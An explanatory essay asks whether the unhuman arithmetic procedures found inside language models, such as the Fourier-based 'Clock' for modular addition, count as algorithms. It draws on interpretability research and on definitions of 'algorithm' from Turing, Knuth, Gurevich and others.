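# Does a correct but unhuman way of doing arithmetic inside a neural network count as an algorithm?

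## The question and the background it needs

An algorithm, in the everyday sense, is a procedure for getting from a question to its answer in definite steps, and the first one most people learn is column addition. To add 36 and 59, you start with the right column, where 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95. Anyone who can add single digits and remember a carry can repeat these steps on numbers of any length.

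Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model (a program trained to continue text) that Anthropic released in October 2024, also gives 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it gets this answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found parallel paths that combine into the right total, with no carry step among them.

Researchers disagree about whether such a method counts as an algorithm, even when they study the same networks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models and concluded that they do arithmetic without an algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models and concluded that all three add by a definite algorithm, the "Clock", which earlier researchers had described and named in much smaller networks. Two of the three, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B,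 were also in the 2024 study, and the third, Llama3.1-8B, is a close relative of a model in that study.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, tend to call a network's computations algorithms before examining them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest as one way of thinking about networks that they "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms". On that usage, any series of internal steps counts as an algorithm, so the question is settled without examining a network. Nikankin and colleagues require a robust procedure that a system can reuse on new problems, and their example is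 a child's vertical addition.

The learned methods are unhuman only in that they differ from the ones people learn at school or commonly use. This difference is not a flaw, because an unhuman method can still give the correct answer every time.

### What happens inside a network

A neural network is made of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, and passes on a result. Training consists of showing the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that its outputs come closer to the right ones. Developers design this process but, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Nobody wrote an addition routine into GPT-J, which has about six billion weights; it learned from text that included some sums.

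A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In GPT-J every whole number up to 361 is a single token, and in Llama3.1-8B every whole number up to 999 is. So the model reads "36 + 59 =" as four tokens, and 36 is not split into a 3 and a 6. This puts the schoolbook method at a disadvantage, since it needs digits in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read one digit at a time might lead to a different conclusion.

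The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its state, and sends the states through a stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J). Each layer does two kinds of work. Attention moves information between positions in the text; it can copy something about 36 from the place where 36 stands to the place of the equals sign, where the answer has to come out. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number, and that number sets how strongly the neuron writes its own fixed pattern into the state. The layer then adds up the results:

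new state = old state + what attention contributes + what the MLP contributes

Because the contributions simply add, a researcher can take one of them out, or exchange it, and leave the others in place.

After the last layer, the network converts the state at the equals sign into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest score. To answer 36 + 59 correctly, it has to give "95" a higher logit than "94", "85" and every other token.

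The question about algorithms concerns what happens inside a forward pass, which is one run from input to logits. Language models can also add in other ways. A model can write out intermediate steps, each of which becomes input to the next pass, and it may well carry out the schoolbook method visibly in that text. A developer can also connect the model to a calculator, whose algorithm then does the adding. Neither case is very puzzling. It is harder to explain how a system trained to predict the next word can calculate 36 + 59 "without writing out each step", as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts it. The forward pass is also short and has the same number of layers for every sum, so the network cannot run extra layers for a hard one.

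Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 and Pythia-6.9B 77.2. These models are small by present standards, and two of them miss about one sum in five, so calling their arithmetic "correct" needs qualification.

### How researchers find out what a part does

A complete list of a network's weights explains very little, just as a list of every connection in a brain would explain very little. So researchers interfere with the network and watch what changes.

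The simplest way to interfere with a network is ablation, which means switching a part off, or holding it at its average value, to see what breaks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to the study of brain lesions. Nikankin and colleagues used it to identify the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. They held everything outside a chosen subset of the model at its average, and that subset alone still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on their arithmetic problems. Such a subset is called a circuit. This one was not especially small, because it included most of the MLPs, though only a few of the attention components.

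Ablation shows that a network needs a part, but it is much weaker evidence of what the part is for. Networks spread information over many neurons, and one neuron often serves several unrelated purposes, so removing it disturbs several functions.

Activation patching is a finer tool. Researchers run the network on 36 + 59 and save its state at one layer, at the position of the first number. They then run it on 16 + 59, where the answer is 75, and during that run they replace the state at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts from 75 towards 95, the saved state held the information about 36 that the network uses. If the output stays at 75, the network had already moved that information elsewhere, or it never depended on this state.

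Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in this way, with pairs of sums that differ in one number, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs. Nikankin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They copied activations from one problem, such as 21 + 17, into an unrelated one, such as 226 − 68, and checked whether the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. So the two camps rely on much the same kind of evidence. Both also patched only on problems that the model had answered correctly, so these experiments describe only how it produces correct answers.

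### Remainders and the clock face

Residues come up often in what networks learn. The residue of a number is what remains after dividing it by a chosen number. For example, 59 divided by 10 leaves 9. A number's residue for 10 is always its last digit. Modular addition keeps only the residue of a sum. Clock arithmetic is modular addition with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. Adding hours on a clock face means turning the hand, and a full turn returns it to where it started.

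To find the residue of a sum, the residues of the two numbers are enough. In symbols, with "mod n" for the residue after division by n:

(a + b) mod n = ((a mod n) + (b mod n)) mod n

For n = 10, the numbers 36 and 59 leave remainders of 6 and 9, which add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the last digit of the full sum, 95, and the calculation never used the tens. But the result carries no information about the size of the sum, since 5, 15, 95 and 195 all leave a remainder of 5. The schoolbook method also writes down a remainder in each column, but it keeps the rest of the information in the carry, which modular addition discards.

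Modular addition is also convenient to study because, for any given n, there are only n × n sums, so a researcher can check every one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (networks with the attention and MLP layers described above) on modular addition and found that the networks had learned to add by rotation about a circle.

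### Function, procedure and hardware

Asking whether a network "has an algorithm for addition" conflates three things that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) explains them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The register performs addition, a function that takes pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The order of the numbers makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing. These properties hold however anyone writes the numbers or carries out the sum. At this level, Marr also includes the reason for computing the function. A shop wants addition rather than multiplication because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing.

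How the register does the arithmetic is a separate question. The answer has two parts, a way of representing the numbers and a procedure for transforming them, and the representation constrains the procedure. Carrying suits ordinary numerals but not Roman ones, because numerals like XXXVI and LIX don't line up in columns. A network that represents numbers as points on a circle uses a third representation, and that alone is reason to expect its procedure to look different.

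The last of Marr's levels is the physical device. Marr observes that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, though the child uses a brain and the register uses wires and transistors. In a neural network, the weights and activations take the place of the wires.

Different procedures can compute the same function. Suppose one person adds 36 and 59 in columns, while another starts at 36 and counts up 59 places. If neither makes a mistake, they will agree on every pair of whole numbers, so nobody could tell from their answers which method each used. But the first method needs two columns and the second needs 59 steps. They also lead to different mistakes. Someone adding in columns might forget the carry and get 85, while someone counting up might lose count and get 94 or 96. Marr thought this was true of algorithms in general, writing that "different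 algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Evidence of this sort persuaded him that his first theory of how the brain matches the images from two eyes was wrong.

Applying the scheme to language models takes some care. We know what function a cash register computes because somebody built it to add. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what training rewards, which for a language model is predicting the next token. The paper reports that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Nothing about counting explains that gap, and the paper suggests that it arises because 30 appears more often in text. GPT-4 is an old model and counting letters is not addition, but the example is a reason not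 to assume that a network which usually gives the right sum is computing only addition.

It is also unclear which of Marr's levels the experimental findings belong to. Ku and colleagues place neurons, circuits and activation patching at the level of the hardware, beside neuroscience, while Millière and Buckner place the same research at the level of the algorithm. A neuron that becomes active whenever the first number is even could be a step in a procedure, or a detail of the wiring that carries out a larger step. Someone who treats each neuron as a step will see many small rules with no plan, while someone who considers many neurons together may see one procedure spread across them. Marr's levels do not settle which view is right.

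The answer matters because nobody can test every sum. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". If a network carries out the schoolbook method without error, knowing the method's two steps is enough to predict its answers for new seven-digit numbers. If it has stored 10,000 answers, its success on those sums is no evidence that it will get another one right. Nikankin and colleagues also care about the distinction because memorising may be good enough for a limited set of problems, while an algorithm extends to new ones.

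When researchers call their description of a network's method an algorithm, they expect it to hold for sums they never ran, and that expectation can turn out to be false. They have experiments on only some hundreds or thousands of sums, and the description fits most of what they saw. If they knew the whole mechanism, down to the last weight, they could work out the network's answer to any sum without deciding what to call the method, so it is fair to object that the word itself predicts nothing.

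## What the word algorithm requires

For most of its history, the word "algorithm" meant something close to the schoolbook method. It comes from the name of al-Khwārizmī, who wrote mathematical textbooks in the ninth century. In the Middle Ages, "algorists" calculated with Arabic numerals while "abacists" used an abacus, and a German dictionary of 1747 still explained *Algorithmus* as addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The computer scientist Donald Knuth tells this history at the start of *The Art of Computer Programming*, in a section reprinted on the publisher's site, InformIT. Under the medieval usage, neither GPT-J's way of adding nor calculation with an abacus would count as an algorithm.

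### The main definitions

The modern meaning comes from logic. In 1936 Alan Turing set out to define exactly what a person can calculate by rote. He supposed that this person writes symbols from a finite set into squares on paper, sees only a few squares at once, and can be in only a limited number of "states of mind". The logician Yuri Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, cites Turing's rule that the symbols in view and the state of mind together determine what the person does next. Column addition fits this description: the symbols in view are the two digits of a column, and the state of mind is either "carry 1" or "carry nothing".

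Turing studied the limits of calculation, and his analysis identifies which functions a rote procedure can compute. It doesn't distinguish between procedures for the same function, such as adding in columns and counting up. As Gurevich wrote in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), "there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes".

Knuth describes an algorithm as "a finite set of rules that gives a sequence of operations" for solving some type of problem, and adds five conditions. The procedure must stop after finitely many steps (finiteness). Each step must leave no doubt about what to do (definiteness), so a recipe that calls for "a dash of salt" is not an algorithm. The procedure takes inputs from specified sets and produces outputs that stand in a specified relation to those inputs. Its operations must be basic enough that someone with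 pencil and paper could, in principle, do them exactly and in a finite time (effectiveness). Knuth calls a procedure that meets the other four conditions but may never stop a "computational method".

Gurevich's conditions are more abstract. They cover sequential algorithms, essentially the only ones in use from antiquity to the 1950s, and Gurevich states them as three postulates:

- Sequential time: there is a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a fixed rule takes each state to the next.
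- Abstract state: a state is a mathematical structure, meaning some objects with functions and relations on them, and it makes no difference to the rule how anyone chooses to represent those objects.
- Bounded exploration: in a single step the rule consults only a limited part of the state, and the limit is the same for every state.

Bounded exploration excludes, for instance, a procedure that inspects every point of a map in one step, however large the map. Gurevich does not require a procedure to stop, because one useful algorithm, the sieve of Eratosthenes, lists prime numbers without ever stopping.

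In *What is an algorithm?* (2000), the logician Yiannis Moschovakis says he thinks an algorithm is a recursive definition, a set of equations that define a function partly in terms of itself. He takes abstract machines to model implementations of algorithms, and describes such a machine by its states, a rule for moving between them, the states in which it stops, and an output. For column addition, the equations would define the last digit of the sum as the last digit of the sum of the two numbers' last digits, and the digits before it as the sum of the numbers formed by the remaining digits, plus any carry. Equations like these can be enough to prove useful facts, and Moschovakis used them to show that one method of sorting n items needs at most n × log₂ n comparisons.

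Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, objects that equations leave out how to calculate. In Moschovakis's theory, the meaning of the equations x⁰ = 1 and xʸ⁺¹ = x × xʸ builds up in stages, starting with the value of x⁰ for every x, then x¹ for every x, then x², and so on. Nobody works out 3² like that, and the theory doesn't specify when to stop and read off the answer.

Robin Hill, in *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), starts from the algorithms that computer scientists name and teach. Hill defines an algorithm as "a finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given", which achieves a given purpose under given provisions. A provision might be that a list is sorted before a search begins. "Imperatively given" means that an algorithm is stated as instructions to follow, so Hill excludes recursive definitions, which Moschovakis identifies with algorithms.

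No definition of "algorithm" is generally accepted. Gurevich doubts that anyone can rigorously define all algorithms at present, because the notion is still expanding. It now includes parallel, quantum and analog algorithms, much as "number" expanded from the counting numbers to fractions, real numbers and complex numbers. If a network's arithmetic fails one of these definitions, that alone is weak evidence that it isn't an algorithm. Failing a condition that all the definitions share would be stronger evidence.

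### A trained network under each condition

GPT-J adding 36 and 59 in one forward pass satisfies finiteness, since it stops after its 28 layers. Many famous algorithms repeat a step until they are done, but none of the definitions requires a loop, so fixed depth does not disqualify the network. Fixed depth does limit how large a problem the network can handle. Knuth notes that Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeats its first step more than a million times for some huge numbers, and 28 layers could not carry out that many repetitions at one per layer. This limit matters for generality, discussed below.

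The network seems to meet the requirement of definiteness even though nobody wrote any instructions, because the weights fix every multiplication and addition. Anyone with the file could print these operations as a very long list of instructions. The list would also have to specify the order of the additions, because computers round their numbers, and adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Without a fixed order, two machines may produce slightly different logits from the same weights.

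Hill's version of the condition is harder to meet. Hill distinguishes an algorithm from any particular written form of it, so an algorithm doesn't have to be written down. But Hill also holds that people must know the whole procedure before they use it, and that nobody can infer its purpose afterwards from what it happens to do. A method that a network has learned fails this test until a researcher works it out and writes it down, which is odd because the computation itself hasn't changed. Hill seems to recognize this difficulty, and leaves open whether there are algorithms that no one can discern.

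Knuth requires only that an algorithm's inputs come from specified sets, so a stated range such as "two whole numbers from 0 to 99" is enough. He restricts Euclid's method to positive whole numbers because people don't agree on what the remainder of −8 divided by −π would be.

GPT-J does worst on the output requirement. If the specified relation is "the output is the sum of the inputs", a model that gets about one sum in five wrong within that range does not satisfy it. Hill would say that an algorithm for addition really adds, and that a wrong answer shows that something failed to carry the algorithm out. We treat a pupil who forgets a carry this way, but we have other evidence that the pupil is using the schoolbook method. Researchers need other evidence for GPT-J too, because otherwise any run of right and wrong answers would count as a badly executed algorithm.

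Knuth says that arithmetic on arbitrary infinite decimals is not effective, because nobody can write such numbers down. A network's computation is effective by this standard, because its activations have a fixed number of digits and a person could in principle do each operation exactly as the computer does it, rounding included. But researchers describe learned arithmetic using angles and cosines, and most cosines have infinite decimals, so their descriptions are not effective if the standard is applied strictly.

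Gurevich is less strict about real numbers. One of Gurevich's examples starts with a continuous curve that is below zero at one end of an interval and above zero at the other. The algorithm repeatedly halves the interval, keeping the half in which the curve crosses zero, until it finds a point where the curve's height is within a chosen margin of zero. The answer is approximate, but people still consider the procedure an algorithm. When adding whole numbers, an approximate total is good enough if it is off by less than a half, because rounding it gives the exact total.

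Gurevich's other postulates cause little trouble. The numbers in the network after each layer make up a state, and the next layer is the rule that produces the next state. Bounded exploration requires a fixed limit on how much information each step uses. Attention can draw on every earlier position in the text, but GPT-J accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and this sum takes four. If texts could be any length, the postulate would fail. The network would then be a parallel algorithm instead of a sequential one.

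Whoever describes an algorithm decides what counts as one step. Gurevich lets a powerful operation, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, count as a single step if the description is at that level. GPT-J's forward pass therefore has a few dozen steps or several billion, depending on the description. Marr's levels raise the same difficulty, and the definitions of an algorithm don't resolve it.

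### The trivial answer and its limit

By these tests alone, every neural network running on a digital computer carries out an algorithm, including one with random weights that answers every sum with "the". Every such network is a finite program with definite weights and definite rules for combining them, and it stops.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of explanation the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output for one input. It is a trace of every multiplication and addition in order. Such a trace is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But they point out that it is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A trace for 36 + 59 also leaves 36 + 58 unexplained. The complete program covers both, but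 it is the same list of weights that GPT-J uses to continue a poem, and nothing in it distinguishes addition from the network's other tasks.

Knuth's conditions also cannot distinguish adding from looking up the answer when the range of inputs is bounded. Suppose someone writes out all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and answers questions by finding the right row. This procedure meets all five conditions: it ends, each step is definite, it has inputs and outputs, and anyone with the list can do it.

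The length of a description can distinguish a general method of addition from a list of answers. For numbers from 0 to 999, a list of every sum grows to a million rows, while the schoolbook method still needs only the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect a good explanation of a network to be short compared with the number of its weights, and not to grow with the number of possible inputs. So it is more useful to ask whether some shorter, general description of a procedure is true of the network.

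To be "true of the network", an explanation has to do more than give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match, layer by layer. "It adds in columns and carries" correctly predicts that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 95 to 36 + 59, so it is behaviourally faithful on that sum, but it is not explanatorily faithful because Lindsey and colleagues found no carry step.

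The phrase "to the extent that" allows a description to be partly true, whereas the definitions of an algorithm don't allow for a network that partly follows one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that there is a single ideal explanation. They support this by arguing that if a network predicts new cases extraordinarily well, it would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond to the structure of the problem. This argument is reasonable for a network that never makes a mistake, but weaker for GPT-J. They also allow that the ideal explanation may sometimes consist of memorised answers or faulty heuristics.

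### Accepted algorithms that few people learn

None of the conditions so far requires an algorithm to resemble what people do, and computer science includes many methods of arithmetic that schools don't teach. Even addition can be done differently in computer hardware. In the schoolbook method, a carry can travel through every column, as it does in 9,999 + 1, so the last column can't be completed until all the others are. A carry-lookahead adder avoids most of this delay by first examining all the columns at once. If the two digits in a column add up to ten or more, the column produces a carry regardless of the columns to its right. If they add up to exactly nine, it passes on any carry it receives. If they add up to eight or less, no carry leaves the column.

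Take 4,736 + 2,265. The units (6 + 5) produce a carry, the tens (3 + 6) and hundreds (7 + 2) pass one on, and the thousands (4 + 2) stop it. The adder then combines neighbouring columns into blocks:

- A block produces a carry if its left part produces one, or if its right part produces one and its left part passes it on.
- A block passes on a carry if both its parts do.

The method combines blocks into larger blocks, so it finds every carry for 64 columns in six rounds instead of 64. Real adders apply the same principle to binary digits. In this example, the method finds all the carries together, and the answer is 7,001. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore handle quite long carries without needing one layer for each column.

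Residue number systems are further from the schoolbook method, because they have no carries between columns at all. They represent a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, the moduli. With the moduli 7, 11 and 13, the sum of 36 and 59 goes like this:

36 → (1, 3, 10)

59 → (3, 4, 7)

sum → (4, 7, 4)

In the last place, 10 + 7 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13. The modular addition in each place is independent of the others. The answer is correct because 95 leaves remainders of 4, 7 and 4.

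Several remainders together can identify a number, although a single remainder gives no information about its size. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if no two of the moduli share a factor greater than 1, every combination of remainders belongs to exactly one number from 0 to one less than the product of the moduli. Here the product is 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. If two numbers have the same three remainders, their difference is divisible by 7, 11 and 13, and therefore by 1,001. Two different numbers from 0 to 1,000 differ by at most 1,000, so they can't have the same three remainders. All 1,001 numbers therefore have different combinations, and since there are exactly 1,001 combinations, every combination belongs to one of the numbers.

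To turn the remainders back into an ordinary number, we use three helper numbers. 715 leaves 1 after division by 7 and nothing after division by 11 or 13. In the same way 364 leaves 1 only for 11, and 924 only for 13. Then

4 × 715 + 7 × 364 + 4 × 924 = 9,104

and 9,104 leaves 95 after division by 1,001.

The method works only for sums below a certain limit, and the result doesn't show when a sum has exceeded it. With these moduli, 600 + 500 comes out as 99, because 1,100 and 99 have the same remainders. Engineers who build such systems choose moduli large enough for the numbers they expect, and they don't take the limit to mean that the method isn't an algorithm.

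Multiplication also has unfamiliar methods. The school method for 36 × 59 takes four single-digit multiplications. In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba found that three multiplications are enough: 3 × 5 = 15, 6 × 9 = 54, and (3 + 6) × (5 + 9) = 126. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 57, and the answer is 1,500 + 570 + 54 = 2,124. The saving is negligible for two-digit numbers, but applied to halves of long numbers, and then to halves of those halves, Karatsuba's method soon becomes faster than the school method.

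For very long numbers, computers use methods based on the Fourier transform. They treat the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial, calculate its values at points spaced around a circle, multiply the values point by point, and convert the results back. For 36 × 59 this gives the same 15, 57 and 54. Some versions work with rounded decimals throughout, so the middle figure might come out as 56.9998, which the program rounds to 57. Rounding is safe if someone has shown that the error stays below a half. Accepted algorithms have therefore used circles and inexact intermediate values, two of the stranger features of learned arithmetic, for decades.

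A procedure can even give the wrong answer sometimes and still be accepted as an algorithm. The Miller–Rabin test for whether a number is prime picks a smaller number at random and uses it to run a check that every prime passes. A composite number (one with smaller factors) passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion.

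Gurevich prefers to say that algorithms are deterministic, and that a randomised one is a deterministic procedure that gets its coin flips from outside. He accepts that one may instead widen the notion of algorithm, as mathematicians widened the notion of number. Either way, an error rate of this kind is very different from GPT-J's. It is proven to hold for every composite number, and more rounds make it smaller. GPT-J's error rate is an average over the sums researchers tried, and if it gets a sum wrong, running the same computation again will not help.

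The proof matters more than the low error rate. A simpler test, based on Fermat's little theorem, is also right about most numbers. But certain composite numbers pass it as primes for nearly every choice of base, so no number of rounds gives a useful bound on the error for all of them.

### Pencil and paper

There is still a serious case for keeping people in the definition. Turing analysed a human clerk, and Knuth's effectiveness condition mentions someone using pencil and paper. On this view, an algorithm is by nature something a person could follow, which is why schoolbook addition is the standard example. A network carries out a physical process to which we assign numbers, and calling that process an algorithm extends a word for a human activity to something that isn't one.

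But a person *could* follow these methods. A patient twelve-year-old could do the sum with remainders above, which needs only short division and small additions. The same is true of Karatsuba's multiplication and of sorting columns into those that produce, pass on or stop a carry. The condition is about what a person must do at each step, not whether anyone would have thought of the steps or would choose to use them. Turing's clerk works by rote and does not need to know why the method works.

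In principle, a person could even follow GPT-J's whole computation. Each token requires roughly six billion multiplications, which would take about 1,900 years at ten seconds each. Nobody could do this in practice, but Knuth separates practice from principle. He counts a procedure for settling whether White can always win at chess as an algorithm, though it would take far longer than anyone could wait. However, a person who did all the multiplications would have followed only the trivial program. The pencil-and-paper condition becomes interesting when we apply it to the shorter description. A person can follow that description on paper if it exists, and if it doesn't, its absence is what counts against the network, whether or not the network's method resembles ours.

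Later theorists have also applied the word to procedures that don't work the way a person does. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, argued in 1980 that Turing's analysis does not apply directly to machines, because a machine can do many things at once, while a person does them one at a time. Gurevich thinks the conditions Gandy proposed for machines fit most real devices poorly, but he agrees that parallel procedures are algorithms. The fact that thousands of GPT-J's neurons work in parallel therefore does not prevent its method from being an algorithm.

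### Range and reason

An algorithm for addition has to work for more than one sum. The mathematician Andrey Markov required in 1954 that the starting data can vary within given limits, and Hill means much the same by "abstract". The schoolbook method has no upper limit, but many accepted methods do. A 64-bit processor adds whole numbers only up to about 18 quintillion in a single operation, and the residue system above stops at 1,000. A network restricted to numbers below 100, or to numbers that fit into one token, can also meet Markov's condition, provided that someone states the range and does not choose it afterwards to leave out the failures.

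One can object that the processor has an advantage because its adder follows a pattern that an engineer knows how to extend to 128 bits, whereas nobody knows which weights to add to GPT-J to make it handle larger numbers. I think whether we know how to extend a device is a better test of our description of it than of the device itself.

In the residue system, for example, adding the modulus 17 extends the same description to numbers up to 17,016, although any device built for the old moduli still only handles numbers up to 1,000. If the description of a network's method can be extended in the same way, the method is general, even if the network uses it only on small numbers. A description that has to name particular sums can't be extended this way.

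There should also be a reason why an algorithm's steps give the right answer, as there is for Euclid's method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, m and n. If m divided by n leaves a remainder r, then m is a multiple of n plus r. Any number that divides both m and n therefore divides r, and any number that divides both n and r divides m. So replacing m and n by n and r keeps the greatest common divisor the same, and the method can repeat this until the remainder is zero. This argument covers all pairs of positive whole numbers. The Chinese Remainder Theorem provides the same kind of general argument for residues. A list of 10,000 sums has no such argument, so someone has to check each row.

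This requirement is easier to dispute than definite steps or a stated range. It isn't among Gurevich's postulates, and a procedure that always gives a total one too high satisfies all of them. Such a procedure is an algorithm, but not for addition, and the dispute about language models is over whether they have an algorithm for addition. Nobody has to know why the steps work. Most children carry the 1 for years before they can explain it, if they ever can. The steps only need to give the sum because of what they do to the numbers. If a network really does turn 36 and 59 into angles and add the angles, school trigonometry explains why this gives the sum.

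## Modular addition by angles

The trigonometry is easiest to follow in modular addition, where the numbers go round in a circle. In small networks trained on this task, Nanda and colleagues found what is now one of the best-understood procedures that a network has learned. They named it Fourier multiplication, but most people call it the Clock, a name other researchers gave it later in 2023.

### The procedure

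Modular addition works like turning the hand of a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. Turning the hand a steps from 0 and then b more steps leaves it pointing at (a + b) mod p.

A network has no hand to turn, but it can store the position of the hand's tip as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. It can also use hands that move k steps for every unit instead of one. This k is the frequency, the number of full turns the hand makes while the number runs from 0 up to p. With w standing for 2πk/p, the angle of k steps, the procedure is as follows:

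1. For each of a few frequencies, convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the angle-addition identities from school:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to p − 1, calculate
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
 and add up the results for all the frequencies. The total is the candidate's score.
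4. Give the candidate with the highest score.

Step 3 amounts to turning the hand back by c steps and checking how close it comes to 0. A network can do this easily because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can serve as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which weighted addition alone can't do.

When p is prime, the right answer always gets the highest score. A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the angle is a whole number of full turns. So a frequency k gives c a score of 1 exactly when p divides k × (a + b − c). A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Since k lies between 1 and p − 1, p can't divide k, so it must divide a + b − c. The only c from 0 to p − 1 that satisfies this is (a + b) mod p. With m frequencies, the right answer scores exactly m,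 and every other candidate scores less.

If p is not prime, the choice of frequencies matters. On a 12-hour clock, a hand with k = 3 makes a quarter turn for every hour, so 2, 6 and 10 o'clock land on the same spot and get the same score. Adding a hand with k = 4 separates them, because that hand points to the same spot only for hours that are 3, 6 or 9 apart. In general, the method works as long as no number greater than 1 divides both p and every chosen frequency.

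Take 17 + 9 modulo 23, where the answer is 3. With k = 1, the number 17 becomes the point (−0.068, −0.998) and 9 becomes (−0.776, 0.631). The identities combine these into (0.683, 0.731), which is the point for 3. So 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 are next to it on the circle and score 0.963. With k = 5, each unit moves the hand by about 78 degrees, so 2 and 4 end up far from 3. Other numbers, 12 and 17, are now its neighbours, but these did badly with k = 1:

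| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.963 | 0.203 | 1.166 |
| 7 and 22 | 0.460 | 0.683 | 1.143 |
| 12 and 17 | −0.776 | 0.963 | 0.187 |

One frequency is enough in exact arithmetic, but a network's scores always contain small errors. The right answer is guaranteed to score highest only if its lead is more than twice the largest error. With k = 1 alone the lead is 0.037, so errors of 0.02 could produce a wrong answer. Using both frequencies raises the lead to 0.83, so errors of 0.4 can't change the answer. The single-frequency lead shrinks as p grows, because neighbours on the circle move closer together. For p = 113, it is only about 0.0015.

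The number of frequencies a network needs grows very slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for frequencies chosen at random. Under this bound, six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance of a lead above 0.6 when the modulus is 113, and thirteen give the same chance of a lead above 1.3 when it is a million. They note that training can also produce networks with a single frequency, but rarely does.

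### The network modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30 per cent) for training and the rest for testing. Each number was an arbitrary token. Nothing in the input showed that 5 is larger than 4 or next to 6, so the network had to learn the order of the numbers from the sums.

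The network first looks up a number's initial state in a table of learned weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the entries in this table rise and fall in waves as the number increases. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They then looked for the products in step 2. In each of the network's four attention heads, the share of attention given to a rather than b rose and fell in waves of a single frequency. A head multiplies this share by what it copies. Two of the heads copy mainly waves of that same frequency, which yields products like cos(wa) cos(wb), while the other two mainly strengthen the original waves. Most of the neurons also fitted the pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines and cosines of one frequency, multiplied at most two at a time, explained over 85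 per cent of the variation in activation. Weighted sums of the neurons matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variation explained. Scores of the form in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on the waves, so the researchers also removed frequencies and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is zero when a network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and about 4.7 when it guesses evenly among 113 answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. When they removed the five frequencies from what the neurons pass on, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. When they kept those five and deleted every other frequency from the logits, the loss fell to 70 per cent below that of the intact network.

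Nanda and colleagues had a formula for what the logits should be, so they could go further than ablation usually allows. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, which means the formula did modular addition better than the network it described.

Four more networks, trained from different random weights, each learned a different set of three or four frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31. The ablations had the same effect on them. So the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses, but not the procedure.

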